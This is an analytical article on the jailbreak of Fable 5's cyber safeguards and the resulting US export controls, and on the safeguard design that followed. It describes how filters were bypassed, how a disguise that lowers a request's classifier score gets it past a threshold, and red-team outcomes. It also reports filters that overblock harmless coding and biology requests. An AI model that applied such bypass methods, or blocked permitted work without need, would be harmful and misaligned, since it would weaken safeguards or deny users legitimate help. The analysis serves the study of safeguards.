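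The order also covered Mythos 5, although defenders who already use the model without Fable 5's filters gain nothing from a way to bypass them. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5.

### The dispute over how serious it was

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic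 had patched the jailbreak. He wrote that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model online over safety, which he found inconsistent for a company that presents itself as safety-first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also rejected the claim that the bypass was not serious, arguing that it let people operate a cyberweapon.

Sacks said he had come to believe this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand, but it fits what other officials told reporters. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments and felt they had "proof" that the findings raised national security concerns. The Decoder reports that officials also complained that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government set up the voluntary review process that the president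 had ordered a week earlier.

In its statement on June 12, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It also suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

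Eighteen days later, Anthropic published more of its evidence, from tests of whether other models could do the same things. The models that could find the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. All eight models tested on the one exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also mentioned the exploit code in this post, which it had not done in the June 12 statement.

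Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find the same flaws, that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, signed the letter and appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. According to her account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into something that ran. She thought this should never have led to export controls.

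Officials were more concerned about what else the bypass might unlock. Fortune (2026) reports that they maintained it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic told them that other models could do the same. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because their capabilities did not exceed those Mythos had reached. On this view, a harmless demonstration does not prove that a technique is safe, because a technique that worked on easy code might also work on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find.

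In a blog post, thezvi, who is scathing about the government's decision, proposes an experiment that could settle this. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would try to exploit it through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and others would try with the weaker models. Anthropic's published comparison does not answer the question because it used only the easy vulnerabilities from Amazon's report.

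Nolan, citing Semafor, also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The accounts also leave unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or only refused to withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had offered both options, while the official who spoke to Axios mentioned only a withdrawal. In any case, 90 minutes is too short to retrain a filter. Sangfor's automated process takes at least 16 hours for a much smaller product. Anthropic could have lowered a filter's threshold faster, but that would have blocked more harmless requests and might not have caught a request that looked like ordinary work.

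### The new filter

Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour it described. Fable 5 now hands the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company does not mention any change to the model's weights.

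The 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or whether it tried variations. Google's tests on Gemini showed that attacks can work much better when someone adapts them to a new defence. The figure is good evidence that the filter blocks people who copy Amazon's method, but it is little evidence of how well the filter blocks people who modify it.

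CAISI also tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and new ones are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it doesn't show how much the new filter improved the safeguards, because it describes the old and new ones in the same terms.

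The fix may have done little to reduce what attackers could get from Anthropic's products. According to the company, Opus 4.8, which answers when the filter blocks Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. The fallback does limit the harm from more dangerous requests, because Opus 4.8 is much less capable than Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

Anthropic has not said how long the filter took to train. It took at most the 18 days between the order and when the order was lifted, but that period also included the review of Amazon's report, negotiations and government testing. The only protection from the bypass during that time was that the model was unavailable to everyone.

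However, the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Poireault (2026) also reported this increase in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but neither he nor Anthropic gave a rate. Programmers probably noticed the change more than most users, because the bypass had involved what Anthropic called routine defensive work, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

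The government therefore accepted a filter that does not stop every jailbreak attempt, even when the technique is already known. Axios had written that one way to resolve the dispute was to make sure Anthropic's models "can't be jailbroken", and The Decoder had warned that a demand for unhackable models would be impossible to meet.

### The safety margin

Anthropic called the bypass minor mainly because it worked only on requests in the safety margin, the harmless requests that a filter blocks on purpose. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber filter is supposed to distinguish.

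| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
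| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, though the margin causes some false positives |

An example with invented scores shows how the margin protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above a threshold $t$. A jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score from $s$ by an amount $\delta$. The request gets through if

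$$s - \delta \le t$$

| Request | Score | Disguise needed at a threshold of 0.8 | Disguise needed at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Ambiguous | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probably harmless | 0.45 | None, the filter allows it | 0.05 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the harmful request much harder to disguise. It also blocks the request that is probably harmless, which a user can then get past the filter by disguising it very slightly. A wide margin blocks more harmless requests, so it leads to more reports of minor jailbreaks. Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin much wider than any it had used before.

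Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

This classification is harder to apply to vulnerability finding than to most other tasks. A request is high-risk or low-risk depending on whether other models could find the same flaw, and a filter usually cannot determine that from the request. The same request might reveal a well-known mistake in one program and an undiscovered flaw in another. Anthropic's claim that Amazon's technique stayed within the margin is true of the flaws in the report, but officials were worried about flaws it did not include.

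### Narrowing the biology filter

The cyber margin affected programmers, but biology users had less access because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic explains that its tests showed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful and useful work can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company released the model with a crude filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

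Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The update came 59 days after the launch, including about 19 days when the model was offline. Fable 5 should now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give health workers more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now the newer Opus 5, so professional researchers cannot yet rely on Fable 5 for drug development.

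Anthropic says that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not publish how often the filter misses them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more permissive one. A developer could cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the filter's threshold. Detailed rules about harmless uses should let a filter block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, as they did for the first Constitutional Classifiers. To show this, a developer would need to report the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and the share of harmless ones that it blocks, both before and after the update. Sangfor published these figures for its role-play and gambling updates.

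In August, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks of any kind, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, applies the figure only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. A professional biologist may have noticed a much smaller drop than 85%.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% reduction

Fable 5.1 came with a new cyber filter as well as new weights. In the announcement, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and says users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention may be a correct block.

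The difference matters because Anthropic also changed what it permits. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The filter still blocks searches in compiled programs, which companies usually distribute instead, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. It also blocks authorised test attacks and exploit writing.

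Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter intervened 100 times: 50 times on vulnerability searches that the rules then forbade and 50 times on harmless coding requests. Allowing all the searches removes 50 interventions without making the filter more accurate. Reducing interventions by 60% then requires only 10 fewer false positives, a 20% drop. Anthropic says that the new permission accounts for part of the reduction but doesn't say how much.

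It is also unclear what the 60% reduction is measured against. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch. If the baseline is the filter that Anthropic added in July, some of the reduction only reverses the extra false positives that the fix for Amazon's bypass introduced.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic defined its improved safeguards as ones that users are less likely to trigger. This definition describes how convenient the safeguards are for users, but not how much protection they give. The *System Card* includes evidence on how much protection the cyber filter gives, but Anthropic did not publish such evidence for the biology update.

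- The filter caught essentially all the examples in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests.
- It blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter did, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the more capable model.
- Against an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.
- Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. They obtained an exploit in four sessions, each time with a second, less capable model supplying critical steps.
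- An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

The outside testers worked under contract to Anthropic, and the company described the results itself. The results still suggest that the new filter reduced interruptions without becoming much easier to break.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after the model identified vulnerabilities in code that Amazon's researchers gave it. Less than three months later, Fable 5.1 would identify vulnerabilities for anyone who asked. When Gray Swan's attacker got the model to find flaws and write inputs demonstrating some of them, Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because its rules allow both. The change supports the company's claim that such work is low-risk. It also shows how much the number of jailbreaks counted depends on what the developer forbids.

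The model itself got slightly worse at refusing harmful requests in the same release. With the production filters off, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests across 16 subjects, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical details. The system prompt on Claude.ai raised the figure to 99.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Developers who use the model without that prompt have to add their own instructions or rely more on the filters.

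Business customers also lost some privacy. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Some companies do not let suppliers store their data. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, and let eligible customers use the model without retention until that system was ready.

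### Anthropic's severity scale

At the time of the withdrawal, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. That version covers only cybersecurity and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
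- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and a public one gets the full score.

The total gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

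A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. In every other case, reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the technique with another open problem.

A jailbreak's score on the first axis can fall over time, because that axis compares it with existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

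The scale is meant to determine how fast a developer responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For a minor jailbreak, the developer can take time to collect harmless requests that resemble it and prepare a more careful update with fewer false positives.

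If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the scale would rate that bypass CJS-0 or close to it. The first axis therefore builds in Anthropic's position in the June dispute. Amazon helped draft the scale, which makes this less one-sided, and reviewers could raise a low score if they thought a technique might unlock more dangerous abilities. But a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 before reviewers consider anything else, so the rating depends heavily on whether the tests use only the examples in a report or also try harder ones.

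### CNAS's proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The two lists overlap on three points.

| Question | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it gives? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
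| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth would distinguish a jailbreak that gets one bad answer from one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours. Anthropic's scale would probably capture some of this difference under capability gain and ease of weaponization. CNAS's axes apply to any subject, including biology, but CNAS does not turn them into a score.

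The larger difference is who makes the judgement. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would use a common scale to set their own priorities and explain them to governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process. The two bodies would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on other companies' models, rate the risk and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

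Such a process would have helped in June, because government testers could have checked for themselves whether GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities and whether variants of the technique produced anything more dangerous. Instead, officials had a report from Amazon, while Anthropic had its own tests and published its detailed comparison only on the day the government lifted the controls.

CNAS also lists responses of increasing strength: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. If a jailbreak has already spread, the government could help likely targets strengthen their security. Neither proposal includes an axis for the disruption the response itself would cause, such as the work users lose while a model is offline or the harmless requests that a hastily built filter blocks.
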